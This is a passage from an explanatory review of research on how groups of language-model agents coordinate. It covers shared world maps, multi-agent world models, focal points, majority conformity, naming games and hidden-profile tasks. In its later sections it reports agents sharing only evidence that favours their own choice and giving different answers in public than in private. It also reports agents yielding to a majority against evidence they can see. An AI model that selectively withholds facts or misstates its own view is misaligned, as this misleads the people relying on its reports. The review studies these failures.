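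Comparing lists of things also leaves out their locations. Two agents that place the same kettle in different rooms get a perfect score, even though the kettle's location is exactly what they need to know. Comparing the branches of the graphs, such as "kettle in kitchen", would detect this disagreement. A belief set also records only what an agent has seen or heard about, not what it would answer or do.

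A better record would separate an agent's own beliefs from its partner's. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built one in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*. If Bob writes that the apple is in the bedroom, Alice records that Bob believes this, without having to add the apple to her own map. Agents send a message only if they notice that their beliefs differ or their plans conflict. In two simulated household benchmarks, this reduced communication by 64 to 79 percent compared with the strongest competing system and made the agents 4 to 28 percent more efficient. In one benchmark, agents using DeepSeek V3.2 delivered 79.7 percent of the objects, compared with 62.9 percent under CoELA, an earlier system with a fixed routine for messages.

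### Newer models, and maps without conversation

The three models that Dongre and Hakkani-Tür tested all date from 2024. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark with some newer models and replaced conversation with software that shared information exactly. When two agents were in the same room, the software could merge their knowledge of objects, with every location correct. It could also show each agent what its partner was doing, such as walking or picking up an apple.

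Merging the maps reduced the steps agents needed but did not make them more successful. Over 1,000 tasks, agents running DeepSeek V3.2 needed 23 percent fewer steps, and their success rate went from 82.3 to 82.2 percent. Agents running Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite needed 25 percent fewer, and their success rate went from 80.4 to 79.9 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of about a point in success rate mean little.

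Seeing the partner's activity prevented more wasted work than merging maps did. For DeepSeek's agents, unnecessary moves fell from 38.2 percent of actions to 28.1 percent when they could see their partner's activity, and to 34.8 percent when they only merged their maps. Part of the difference may be because agents that could see their partner's activity also received what the partner could see at that moment. Even a complete map doesn't show which agent will fetch an object. In a separate test, two older Llama models had a complete and correct map from the start, and at least 86 percent of their unnecessary work remained.

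For the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, merging maps without showing the partner's activity lowered the success rate from 60.9 to 54.3 percent. The merged entries did not show their source, and Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that when objects suddenly appeared or moved, the model could not connect the change to its partner's work. They did not test this explanation, but labelling each entry with its source would be a simple precaution.

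These agents differed from the talking robots in more than how they communicated, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that the talking robots' trouble came from the messages they wrote and how they used them, because sharing accurate information did little harm to the stronger models.

The simulator also gave every object a name that both agents used. In Davidson, Fourney and colleagues' *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), agents had to agree on names themselves. Two agents each received a map of the same small maze with about half of the squares hidden, and they had to agree on every move. In a run with two copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave coordinates as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The agents did not notice at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same squares under both readings. But coordinates such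 as (1,2) referred to a different square for each agent.

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models, and almost all did worse working with a copy of themselves than working alone. The need to combine two maps explains only part of this. When a single agent received both half-maps, about a third of the models did significantly worse than with one complete map, but conversation caused a further drop for almost every model. The opening messages affected performance. OpenAI's o3 began by defining a coordinate system and asking for the squares it lacked, while the weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained only the symbols on its map. Letting a stronger model write the opening messages before a weaker one took over closed much of the gap.

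*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three requirements for a useful exchange: the format must preserve the information needed for the decision, the sender must pick the relevant evidence, and the receiver must use it correctly. The Grok agents did not meet the third requirement, and most of the household robots' mentions did not meet the second.

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) examined the format of the messages agents exchange. Its agents worked on the same kind of maze but could send only a proposed move or a probability for each possible move. A proposed move doesn't show how close the decision was. In a simplified puzzle, two ideal agents who held three yes-or-no facts between them made the wrong choice a quarter of the time when they exchanged only their preferred actions, while exact probabilities let them combine everything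 they knew. But language models' stated probabilities were often no more useful than proposed moves. They became more useful after the researchers corrected them based on how often such statements had been right.

Newer models still have trouble coordinating by chat alone. In *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 3 to 20 agents with private information and different skills worked together in an online role-playing game. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest success rate, 52 percent across 100 tasks, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 45 percent. All four models tested were smaller or cheaper than the leading models of late 2026.

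### World models that agents learn

A world graph records where things are but not what will happen next. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error to earn rewards, a neural network can learn to predict the next observation and reward from past experience. Agents can then practise on sequences of predicted steps, which researchers call imagination, so they need less experience in the real environment.

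When there are several agents, a world model can't predict well from one agent's action alone. In combat tasks from the game StarCraft II, whether an enemy survives depends on which targets the whole team attacks. A model that receives every agent's action can predict this. But if an agent learns to act using all the information in such a model, it will lack most of that information when it has to act alone. *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) calls this difference between training and acting alone "latent state drift".

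*MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) divides the model into a local and a joint part. The local part condenses one agent's observations and actions into an internal state, and the agent chooses its actions based on that state alone. The joint part takes all the agents' states and actions and predicts a compressed code of each agent's next observation. During imagined practice, the local part processes this code as it would a real observation, so agents learn to act on the kind of state they will have later.

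After training, the joint part is no longer used. Each agent runs its own copy of the local part, with the same weights as the others but its own history. The agents have therefore learned from common experience but can still represent the current battle differently.

Kaplowitz and colleagues tested MA-JEPA on eight StarCraft tasks, with 100,000 to 400,000 steps of experience. Its average win rate was 84 percent, compared with 34 percent for MAPPO, a standard method without a world model. DMAWM, another system with a world model, averaged 86 percent, so the advantage over MAPPO is not specific to MA-JEPA's design. On the hardest task, MA-JEPA won 66 percent of games and DMAWM won 50 percent, while MAPPO won none. The averages are based on at most three training runs per task.

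Agents can also learn separate world models and exchange messages based on them. *Dreamer-CPC* (Takayama, Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2026) tests this with two agents in a simple game. One agent sees an object falling but cannot act, and loses sight of it for part of the fall. The other moves a catcher but sees where the object is only when it is too late to move. Each agent's model tracks what the agent has observed, and the agent's messages come from the model's internal state, so the first agent can still send useful messages while the object is out of sight.

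The catcher's average score was 28.5 with these messages and 5.9 without any. When the agents could see all of each other's observations, it was 38.2, so the messages provided about 70 percent of the possible gain. Messages based only on the sender's current observation did not raise the score, which was 5.5. The researchers designed the game themselves and did not analyse what the messages meant.

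Prediction errors build up because each imagined step starts from the one before. If every step had an independent 95 percent chance of being right, a sequence of 15 steps would be entirely right only 46 percent of the time. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a single illegal action can lead to an impossible state and spoil the rest of the sequence, so its system prevents such actions. On a task where units must repeatedly approach an enemy, strike and retreat, MA-JEPA won 74 percent of games, compared with 96 percent for DMAWM. Kaplowitz and colleagues suspect that this pattern takes longer than the sequences the agents practised on.

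Teammates are a further source of error because they change as they learn. A model fitted to one teammate's habits may predict badly when those habits change or a new teammate arrives. In *Dreaming of Others*, Leroy-Stone (2026) proposes giving each agent's world model a separate part for its teammates, which the agent could update without relearning how the environment works. The proposal has no experimental results yet.

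Szlatincsán and colleagues' household agents show that wrong predictions about a partner can hurt performance. In some runs, the researchers told each agent to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own, which lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. An agent that wrongly expects its partner to fetch a cup may leave it where it is.

The loss was smaller when DeepSeek's agents had more information to base their predictions on. Without any shared information, they predicted the right type of action about 30 percent of the time, even when the partner's current action counted as a correct answer, and success fell by 7.1 points. When they could merge their maps and see each other's activity, they were right about half the time and success fell by 2.4 points. Szlatincsán and colleagues advise that agents confirm such predictions by observation before acting on them.

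## How groups of agents converge on one answer

The silent household robots usually picked the same action at the same moment, probably because both ran on the same model. Agents can also converge because they see what the others have chosen and follow the majority. These two causes need different remedies, because hiding the agents' choices from each other stops them from following a majority but doesn't remove any preferences they share from training.

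### Focal points

Suppose two players must each name a number from 1 to 100 without talking, and win a prize only if both name the same number. The prize is the same whichever number they match on, yet people often choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such answers focal points. They stand out for reasons unrelated to the prize, and they help players coordinate only if they stand out to both.

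*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) compares how well people and language models find focal points. It uses 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The options in one question are Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Players answer under one of three instructions: pick any option, guess what a partner will pick, or coordinate with a partner who is also trying to match.

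The score depends on how likely two randomly chosen answers are to be the same. If $n_j$ of $n$ answers are for option $j$, and there are $k$ options, the normalised coordination index is

$$\text{NCI} = k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{n_j(n_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

With five options, identical answers score 5 and random answers score about 1. If six of ten players choose Saturday night and four choose Friday lunchtime, the score is 2.33. The table gives average scores for people, three pooled Llama models and two pooled Qwen models.

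| Questions | Instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | Pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham | Coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People hardly agreed when they picked an option without trying to match each other. When they did try, their scores rose by well over half, while the models' scores rose by only 8 to 13 percent. Most of the models' agreement therefore came from preferences they would have shown anyway. The comparison also favours the models, because the researchers asked them each question 90 times and many of the matching answers came from the same model.

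When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions. The models scored higher when they all came from one family. The paper states that people still did better when guessing or coordinating, but the averages it reports are higher for the Llama models in both cases.

The models did worst where people share a cultural association. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from the list of times, while the models split between two answers. People mostly chose Florida from a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, while the models tended to take whichever option came first. In a question about prizes, people trying to coordinate converged on money and scored 4.33, while the models scored 2.71. The models scored slightly higher, 2.8, when they were not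 trying to match.

More reasoning did not help the models coordinate. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option in the list, which works only if its partner receives the options in the same order. Prompts that mentioned the location did help, and models told that they and their partners were in Nottingham matched or exceeded people's scores.

Models that coordinate well with each other don't necessarily coordinate well with people. When told to choose the option most unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. With that instruction, they coordinated about as well as people did, but on a different answer. A sample that mixed people's answers with GPT-oss-120B's scored 0.87 lower on the Nottingham coordination task than a sample of people alone.

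### Playing with a copy or a stranger

Two agents on different models may find different answers natural. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a two-player game. Alice sees a cat or a dog that a wall hides from Bob, and Bob must guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal to Bob by switching on a light, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. Either player can also end the game early, which gains the pair a point or less.

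If both players take "light on" to mean the same animal, they earn 10 points every time, but they cannot agree on a code beforehand. If they happen to use the same code with probability $p$, relying on the light earns $20p - 10$ points on average. Removing the wall guarantees 5 points, so the light is the better choice only if $p$ is above 0.75. For players who know nothing about each other, $p$ is one half and the light earns nothing on average.

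Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for the cat, so it coordinated well with itself. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "light on" to mean the dog. In its written reasoning, each model called its own code the usual or natural one. Pairs of different models generally scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed.

Agents sometimes failed even when their partner was a copy of themselves. Grok 4.1 Fast switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so even another Grok could not tell from the light which animal its partner had seen. When paired with copies, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 often failed in seven of nine small games. Telling the agents that their partner was a copy made their results worse. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75 percent of the time, but once told, it did so only about 5 percent of the time and otherwise always switched on the light. It behaved as if it and its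 copy shared a code, which they did not.

Stronger models did not reliably do better. The small models Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think found the safe strategy, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

The agents also behaved differently when the researchers replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, or translated the game into German, although the payoffs stayed the same. Two copies of one model may therefore fail to coordinate if they read the same website in different languages.

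Hayler and colleagues improved coordination by giving every agent the same short text of general principles for playing with an unknown partner. In the cat and dog game, the agents then consistently chose the safe 5 points. This small piece of common information worked even though it did not specify which animal the light stood for.

### Shared errors

Similar preferences help agents agree on an arbitrary choice, but similar errors make their agreement less informative. Suppose three agents each have a 70 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78 percent of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time, the same as a single agent. Copied memory entries can also make a majority less reliable, but shared weights can do so even if the agents never read each other's work.

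In *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), each agent in a group sees a small piece of a hidden flag, and the group has to work out which country the flag belongs to. In one test, agents worked in teams of eight and could see every member's current answer. Teams that mixed GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams built on either model alone.

On their own, the two models were about equally accurate but made different errors. GPT-5.4's wrong answers were more likely than GPT-4o's to be countries whose flags could not contain the piece the model had seen. In a mixed team, each model may therefore be less likely to support the other's errors. But the two models also responded differently to other agents' answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from their different errors.

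### The pull of the majority

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; later version in *Science Advances*, 2026) isolated the effect of seeing what others choose. Half the agents in a group start with one meaningless opinion and half with another. One agent at a time receives a list of everyone else's current opinion and answers with the opinion it wants to support. The agents have no memory of earlier rounds, and nothing in the prompt tells them to agree. The researchers labelled the opinions with letters because the models strongly preferred "yes" over "no".

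Let $m$ be the difference between the number of agents on each side, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports the first opinion, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone supports the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is approximately

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

where $\beta$ is the majority force. With $\beta = 0$, an agent in effect tosses a coin. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first opinion, so that $m = 0.2$. With $\beta = 0.5$, an agent joins them with a probability of 55 percent, and with $\beta = 3$ the probability is 77 percent. Physicists use the same formula to describe how atoms in a magnet align. It fitted nine of the ten models well, the exception being GPT-3.5 Turbo.

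If the majority force $\beta$ is below 1, the group stays close to an even split. Above 1, a majority forms, but the group reaches full agreement quickly only if $\beta$ is greater than about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$, where $N$ is the size of the group. This is because even in a unanimous group, each agent has a small chance, roughly $e^{-2\beta}$, of switching when it answers. If every agent answers once, about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ of them switch, which is fewer than one only if $\beta$ exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$. To agree quickly, a group of 50 therefore needs a majority force of about 2, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5.

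For most models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew. Together, the two effects limit the size of a group that can reach full agreement in a reasonable time. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. When 150 agents running Llama 3 70B failed to agree, the researchers split them by opinion and ran each group again. The groups kept splitting until they were small.

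These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the limits are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. More capable models generally had higher limits, but not always. The version of GPT-4o that De Marzo and colleagues tested was a month newer than the version of GPT-4 Turbo, yet its limit was less than a tenth as high. They also compare the limits with the roughly 200 relationships a person is thought to be able to maintain, but the comparison is loose because the agents only read a list of letters.

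A group that has followed a majority can be hard to change. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up study with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on topics such as environmental policy. Groups of 50 agents often settled for a long time on an opinion that their members were individually inclined to reject, because early interactions happened to favour it. A few agents programmed never to change their opinion could also win over the rest, who kept the new opinion after those agents left. ScienceAlert suggests that agents working on shared code might similarly keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common there.

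### Groups whose members meet in pairs

Agents often see only a few of the others' choices. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examines this in a version of the naming game, which researchers use to study how conventions form. Two agents at a time meet at random, and each chooses one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings.

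To simulate very large groups, the researchers first worked out how likely a model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories. The simulated agents drew their choices from these probabilities. The researchers tested eleven pairs of words, including pairs that name social groups, with Phi-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. All the agents in a group used the same model.

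Groups often did not choose what their members' first choices would suggest. Some strengthened a preference their members already had, some developed a clear preference although their members had started out neutral, and some settled on the word their members had initially liked less. With the pair "her" and "his", for example, agents on all four models began with nearly the same inclination, but the Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and the GPT and Llama groups on "his".

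An agent's first choice doesn't reliably predict the answer its group will converge on, because the agent makes that choice with an empty memory. Every later choice depends on the agent's history, and the agent may respond to a mixed history in a way that its first choice doesn't reveal. In the standard mathematical model of the naming game, where agents have a fixed preference, a group can only strengthen that preference.

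Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of 3 settled on "African" 60 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for groups of 10, 98 percent for groups of 100 and 100 percent for groups of 1,000. A few chance matches early on can determine the outcome in a small group, but they largely cancel out in a large one, so the outcome depends on the model's tendencies. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

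Group size could reverse the result. Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Testing one agent, or groups of only one size, would have missed this change. Flint and colleagues use "bias" to mean only a difference between the agents' initial preference and the group's choice, and they do not claim that either word is the better outcome.

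### Memory and the shape of the network

In many systems, each agent interacts with only some of the others. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the naming game 432 times on eight networks of 16 agents, in which each agent had three neighbours. The agents were all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They chose among ten letters and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. In each of 1,600 rounds, one pair of neighbours played.

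In the four networks that the researchers call decentralised, short paths connect all the agents. In the four centralised ones, agents form clusters or depend on a few others to connect them, so the paths are longer. A run counted as settled once the number of letters in use no longer rose noticeably above its final level, even if several letters remained.

| Network | Interactions remembered | Rounds to settle | Matches in the last 50 rounds |
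|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralised | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralised | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

Agents with longer memory settled more slowly in decentralised networks and faster in centralised ones. In a decentralised network, an agent sees letters from many parts of the group, and a long memory keeps letters in its context after others have abandoned them. In a centralised network, neighbours in a cluster mostly repeat the same letter to each other, so a long memory helps them commit to it quickly, but different clusters may commit to different letters. Centralised networks ended with more letters in use than decentralised ones, and longer memory increased the number in both.

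In a centralised network, agents that remembered ten interactions matched their neighbours 89 percent of the time, but the group as a whole often had no common letter. A developer who measures only whether neighbouring agents work well together could miss this split. The agents that connected different clusters matched least often because their neighbours were using different letters, and longer memory made this worse.

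The agents mostly chose the letter that their partners had used most, a rule called fictitious play. If a letter makes up a share $b$ of the partner choices an agent remembers, its expected score is $100b - 50(1-b)$, which is 55 points for a letter that partners chose seven times out of ten. Fictitious play predicted the agents' choices better than a rule based on which letters had earned them points. This may be partly because the agents were prompted to use their history to work out which letter was most likely to succeed.

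Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also showed 240 of the agents' histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95 percent of cases, and GPT-4o mini did in 94 percent, so mixing models from different companies would probably have added little variety here. However, the researchers did not rerun the whole game with these models, and small disagreements could add up over 1,600 rounds.

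### When one answer is correct

The Flag Game has a correct answer, so a group can agree on a wrong one, whereas in the naming game agents can settle on any letter. Pavlova and Tanaka varied the size of groups made up entirely of GPT-4o agents, in which one agent at a time sent another its guess about the country. They counted a run as a consensus if at least 85 percent of the agents named the same country at the end, and as polarised if there was no consensus and at least two countries were each named by a quarter or more of the agents.

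On average, agents identified a flag's country most accurately in groups of 16. Smaller groups more often agreed on the wrong country, while larger groups more often split between the correct country and a plausible rival. In one example, the flag was France's. A piece showing only red and white could also come from Peru's flag, but a piece with blue rules Peru out. The group of four did not have enough decisive evidence, the group of 16 correctly agreed on France, and the group of 64 split between France and Peru.

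Pavlova and Tanaka explain this with a model in which some agents have evidence that convinces them of the true country, some have evidence that convinces them of the rival, and the rest copy what they hear. Suppose each agent has a 20 percent chance of getting convincing evidence for the true country and a 10 percent chance of getting it for the rival. The probability that nobody in the group has a given kind of evidence is

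$$(1 - 0.2)^N \quad \text{for the true country,} \qquad (1 - 0.1)^N \quad \text{for the rival.}$$

In a group of four, no agent has convincing evidence for the true country 41 percent of the time, so the group may settle on a wrong answer by chance. In a group of 16, no agent has convincing evidence for the true country only 3 percent of the time, but no agent has it for the rival 19 percent of the time. A group of 64 almost always includes agents with convincing evidence for each country. Neither convinced side changes its answer, and if the undecided agents copy both sides equally readily, about two thirds of the group ends up naming the true country and one third the rival.

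This explains why large groups split, but not why accuracy falls. If agents copied either answer equally readily, the average share naming the true country would keep rising with group size. To reproduce the peak, Pavlova and Tanaka also had to assume that undecided agents lean towards one answer, and they used the measured mix of evidence in each run. They chose some of the model's values to fit the experiments, so the fit is weak evidence for the explanation.

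Good evidence also helped less in large groups. When the researchers gave one eighth of the agents a piece of evidence that clearly identified the flag, average accuracy rose by 40 percentage points in groups of 8, but by only about 17 in groups of 128.

Agents may also follow others against evidence they can see. When a piece of a flag matched only one country, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 kept naming that country even when most of the messages in their memory named another, but Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly gave way. Dolan reports a similar result from a second follow-up to the majority experiments, in which models compared the lengths of lines. The models were always right when alone, but they often chose a wrong answer after reading that a group had chosen it, especially a group of "scientists" or "judges". An agent that gives way may or may not have changed its private answer.

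### Comparing the experiments

Only the last two experiments in the table require every agent to get a fact right. In the cat and dog game, Bob's guess can be right or wrong, but either code for the light works equally well.

| Experiment | What an agent can see | Is there a correct answer? | Effect of a larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal-point questions | The options | No, any match counts | Not tested |
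| Cat and dog | Alice sees the animal, Bob usually only the light | Yes for the animal, no for the code | Not tested |
| Majority force | Every other agent's current opinion | No | Full agreement becomes harder |
| Naming game with two words | Its last five meetings | No | One word wins more reliably |
| Naming game on networks | Its last 2 to 10 interactions with neighbours | No | Not tested |
| Flag Game | A piece of the flag and other agents' messages | Yes | Fewer wrong consensuses, more splits |
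| Comparing lines | The lines and the group's answer | Yes | Can change how often agents conform |

The effect of group size varies between settings, even for the same model. In the majority-force experiment, where agents saw a full list of opinions, GPT-4o groups could reach agreement up to a size of about 80. In the two-word naming game, where agents met in pairs and remembered only recent meetings, GPT-4o groups of 1,000 still settled on one word. In the Flag Game, where agents had separate pieces of evidence about a flag, GPT-4o groups were most accurate at 16. A safe group size measured in one of these settings therefore can't be carried over to another.

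The meaning of a split also depends on whether there is a correct answer. When there is none, two clusters that use different letters have failed to form a convention. In the Flag Game, which has a correct answer, a split lowers average accuracy, but Pavlova and Tanaka consider it less dangerous than a wrong consensus because some agents still support the true answer and could correct the others.

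## Why groups miss facts that only one agent holds

In the Flag Game, agents sent each other guesses about a country. Agents that can write freely could also share the evidence behind their guesses, but experiments with people and with language models show that groups often discuss a question at length without mentioning the fact that would settle it.

### The hidden profile task

Social psychologists study this problem with hidden profiles, which are decisions where the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, while facts each known to only one member reveal the right one. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates in a mock election for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. When every student read all of these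 points, 83 percent of the groups chose A.

In one hidden version, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones. For B, each student read all four good points but only one of the bad ones. Together, the four students still had every fact. Only 24 percent of these groups chose A, although the students knew that others might have read different facts. Discussion raised support for B, the worse choice, from 61 to 75 percent of individual students.

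Stasser and Titus explain this with two biases. The first is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each of four members has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76 percent of the time, and a fact known to only one comes up 30 percent of the time. The second is that people tend to argue for the option they already prefer, and in a hidden profile the shared facts have shaped that preference.

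Later studies found the same pattern. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) cites a review of 65 studies, which found that groups discussed far more shared than unshared information, and that groups whose information was split among members solved hidden profiles much less often than groups with complete information. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) found that only the amount of unshared information discussed affected the quality of a group's decision.

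### Eleven facts about an evacuation

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profile tasks for language models. In one task, four agents lead a village and must evacuate it to West City, East Town or North Hill. They all know seven facts:

- A bridge over the river leads to West City.
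- A tunnel leads to East Town.
- A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill.
- West City has hotels with supplies.
- East Town offers shelter and volunteers.
- North Hill has a usable school, but it lacks privacy.
- A mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill.

Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't:

- Agent 1 knows that the river is just below the bridge.
- Agent 2 knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.
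- Agent 3 knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- Agent 4 knows that a massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The driveway to North Hill is the only safe route, because water from the dam will flood the bridge and the fire is blocking the way through the tunnel. But North Hill looks worst on the facts that all the agents share, so they have to combine their individual facts to find the safe route. Agent 4, for example, knows about the fire but not where the truck was going.

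Nobody tells the agents that their facts differ. They take turns to write one or two sentences, and each votes at the end.

Li and colleagues designed three tasks by hand and adapted five from studies with people. For the rest, they had GPT-4.1 write 200 candidates. In each, the shared facts had to favour a wrong option, even when combined with any one hidden fact, and identifying the right option had to require every hidden fact. GPT-4.1 agents then answered each candidate without discussion, in ten sessions with all the facts and ten with only their own. Fifty-seven candidates passed, meaning the agents were right at least 80 percent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 percent of the time with only their own.

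Across 15 models, agents were right 30.1 percent of the time after discussing a task in a group, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 67.1 percent after discussion and 98.1 percent with all the facts. Better individual reasoning didn't reliably help groups. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower in groups than alone with all the facts, and GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion.

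### People and GPT-4.1 compared

Li and colleagues also gave the three hand-made tasks to 96 people in groups of four. The groups chatted for 15 minutes, and members earned a dollar for a right answer and another if the whole group was right.

| | Own facts, before discussion | Own facts, after discussion | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

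Discussion closed about 54 percent of the gap between partial and full information for people, and about 31 percent for GPT-4.1. The size of this difference is uncertain because there were only 24 human groups and three tasks. But the table shows that people have the same problem, and that GPT-4.1's low score in groups isn't due to an inability to solve the tasks.

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found a sharper contrast on the Wason task, a logic puzzle about cards. When only one member had initially picked a card, human groups almost always brought it up early, while groups of language models often never mentioned it. The card was part of that member's own answer, which people may find easier to volunteer than a background fact.

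### Failing to share or failing to use

A group can miss a decisive fact because nobody mentions it or because nobody draws the right conclusion from it. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues attached everything each agent knew to its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7 to 92.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 percent. The agents could evidently use the facts once they had them.

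In another version, an extra agent summarised the group's discussion after each round. GPT-4.1 reached only 24.1 percent, because a summary can't contain a fact that no agent has mentioned. But Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.3 percent, so some of its groups may have mentioned useful facts and then lost track of them.

Li and colleagues conclude that agents don't consider what others might know but haven't said. The agents settle on an option that the shared facts support before anyone has asked for more information. In the more successful discussions, agents remarked that a fact was new to them and asked what else the others knew, while in the less successful ones they quickly agreed on East Town.

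Longer discussions and most changes to the instructions did little to fix this. The table shows GPT-4.1's results on three tasks.

| Condition | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 10.8% |
| 10 rounds | 20.0% |
| 15 rounds | 23.3% |
| 20 rounds | 13.3% |
| Told to be cooperative | 20.0% |
| Told to reason step by step | 22.2% |
| Told that agents have different information | 36.7% |
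| Told to share all their information | 46.7% |

The drop at 20 rounds may be chance, because these scores are very uncertain. The two most helpful instructions directly addressed the agents' failure to exchange facts, which fits the diagnosis. Even so, agents told to share everything scored well below the 73.3 percent that single agents reached with all the facts. The limit of one or two sentences per message may have held them back, because an agent can't easily fit eight facts into that space.

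In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that message length can greatly affect how well agents do on legal tasks that require finding the important facts in documents. When the cap on a message rose from 32 to 128 tokens, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 55.3 to 78.6 percent. Raising the cap to 256 tokens brought no further gain.

Larger groups gained less from discussion in HiddenBench. For GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three, 25 in groups of four, 6 in groups of five, 20 in groups of six and 1 in groups of seven. Each of the three largest sizes had only five tasks, which may explain the uneven decline. Larger groups need to share more facts. If each hidden fact has an 80 percent chance of coming up, a group of three hears all its facts 51 percent of the time and a group of seven only 21 percent of the time. Accuracy could therefore fall even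 if agents in larger groups shared facts just as readily.

Agents may also choose which facts to share. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five agents a hiring decision in which the candidate with more good points was the right choice. A shared briefing listed three points for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents also had private notes with one point for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so each of these agents saw the weaker candidate ahead 4–3. In each round, an agent could show the others one of its notes.

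Models that reason before answering mostly shared notes that supported their own choice, much as Stasser and Titus described in people. Groups with GPT-4o-mini, an older model without such reasoning, more often collected enough evidence but made less use of it. Separately, agents can give a different answer in public than in private.

Asking agents for facts can also fail if the questions are too narrow. In Park and colleagues' finance tasks, either a coordinator questioned one agent at a time or the agents took turns. Taking turns worked better, by 17.8 points when each agent had one key fact and by 31.4 points when one agent had nearly all of them. In the second case, the coordinator's specific questions drew out only part of what that agent knew. When the researchers replaced those questions with "It is your turn to contribute", the extra disadvantage in that case disappeared.

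### A protocol for exchanging facts

Li and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a short communication protocol. Under it, agents aren't told that their information differs, and they don't have to disclose everything.

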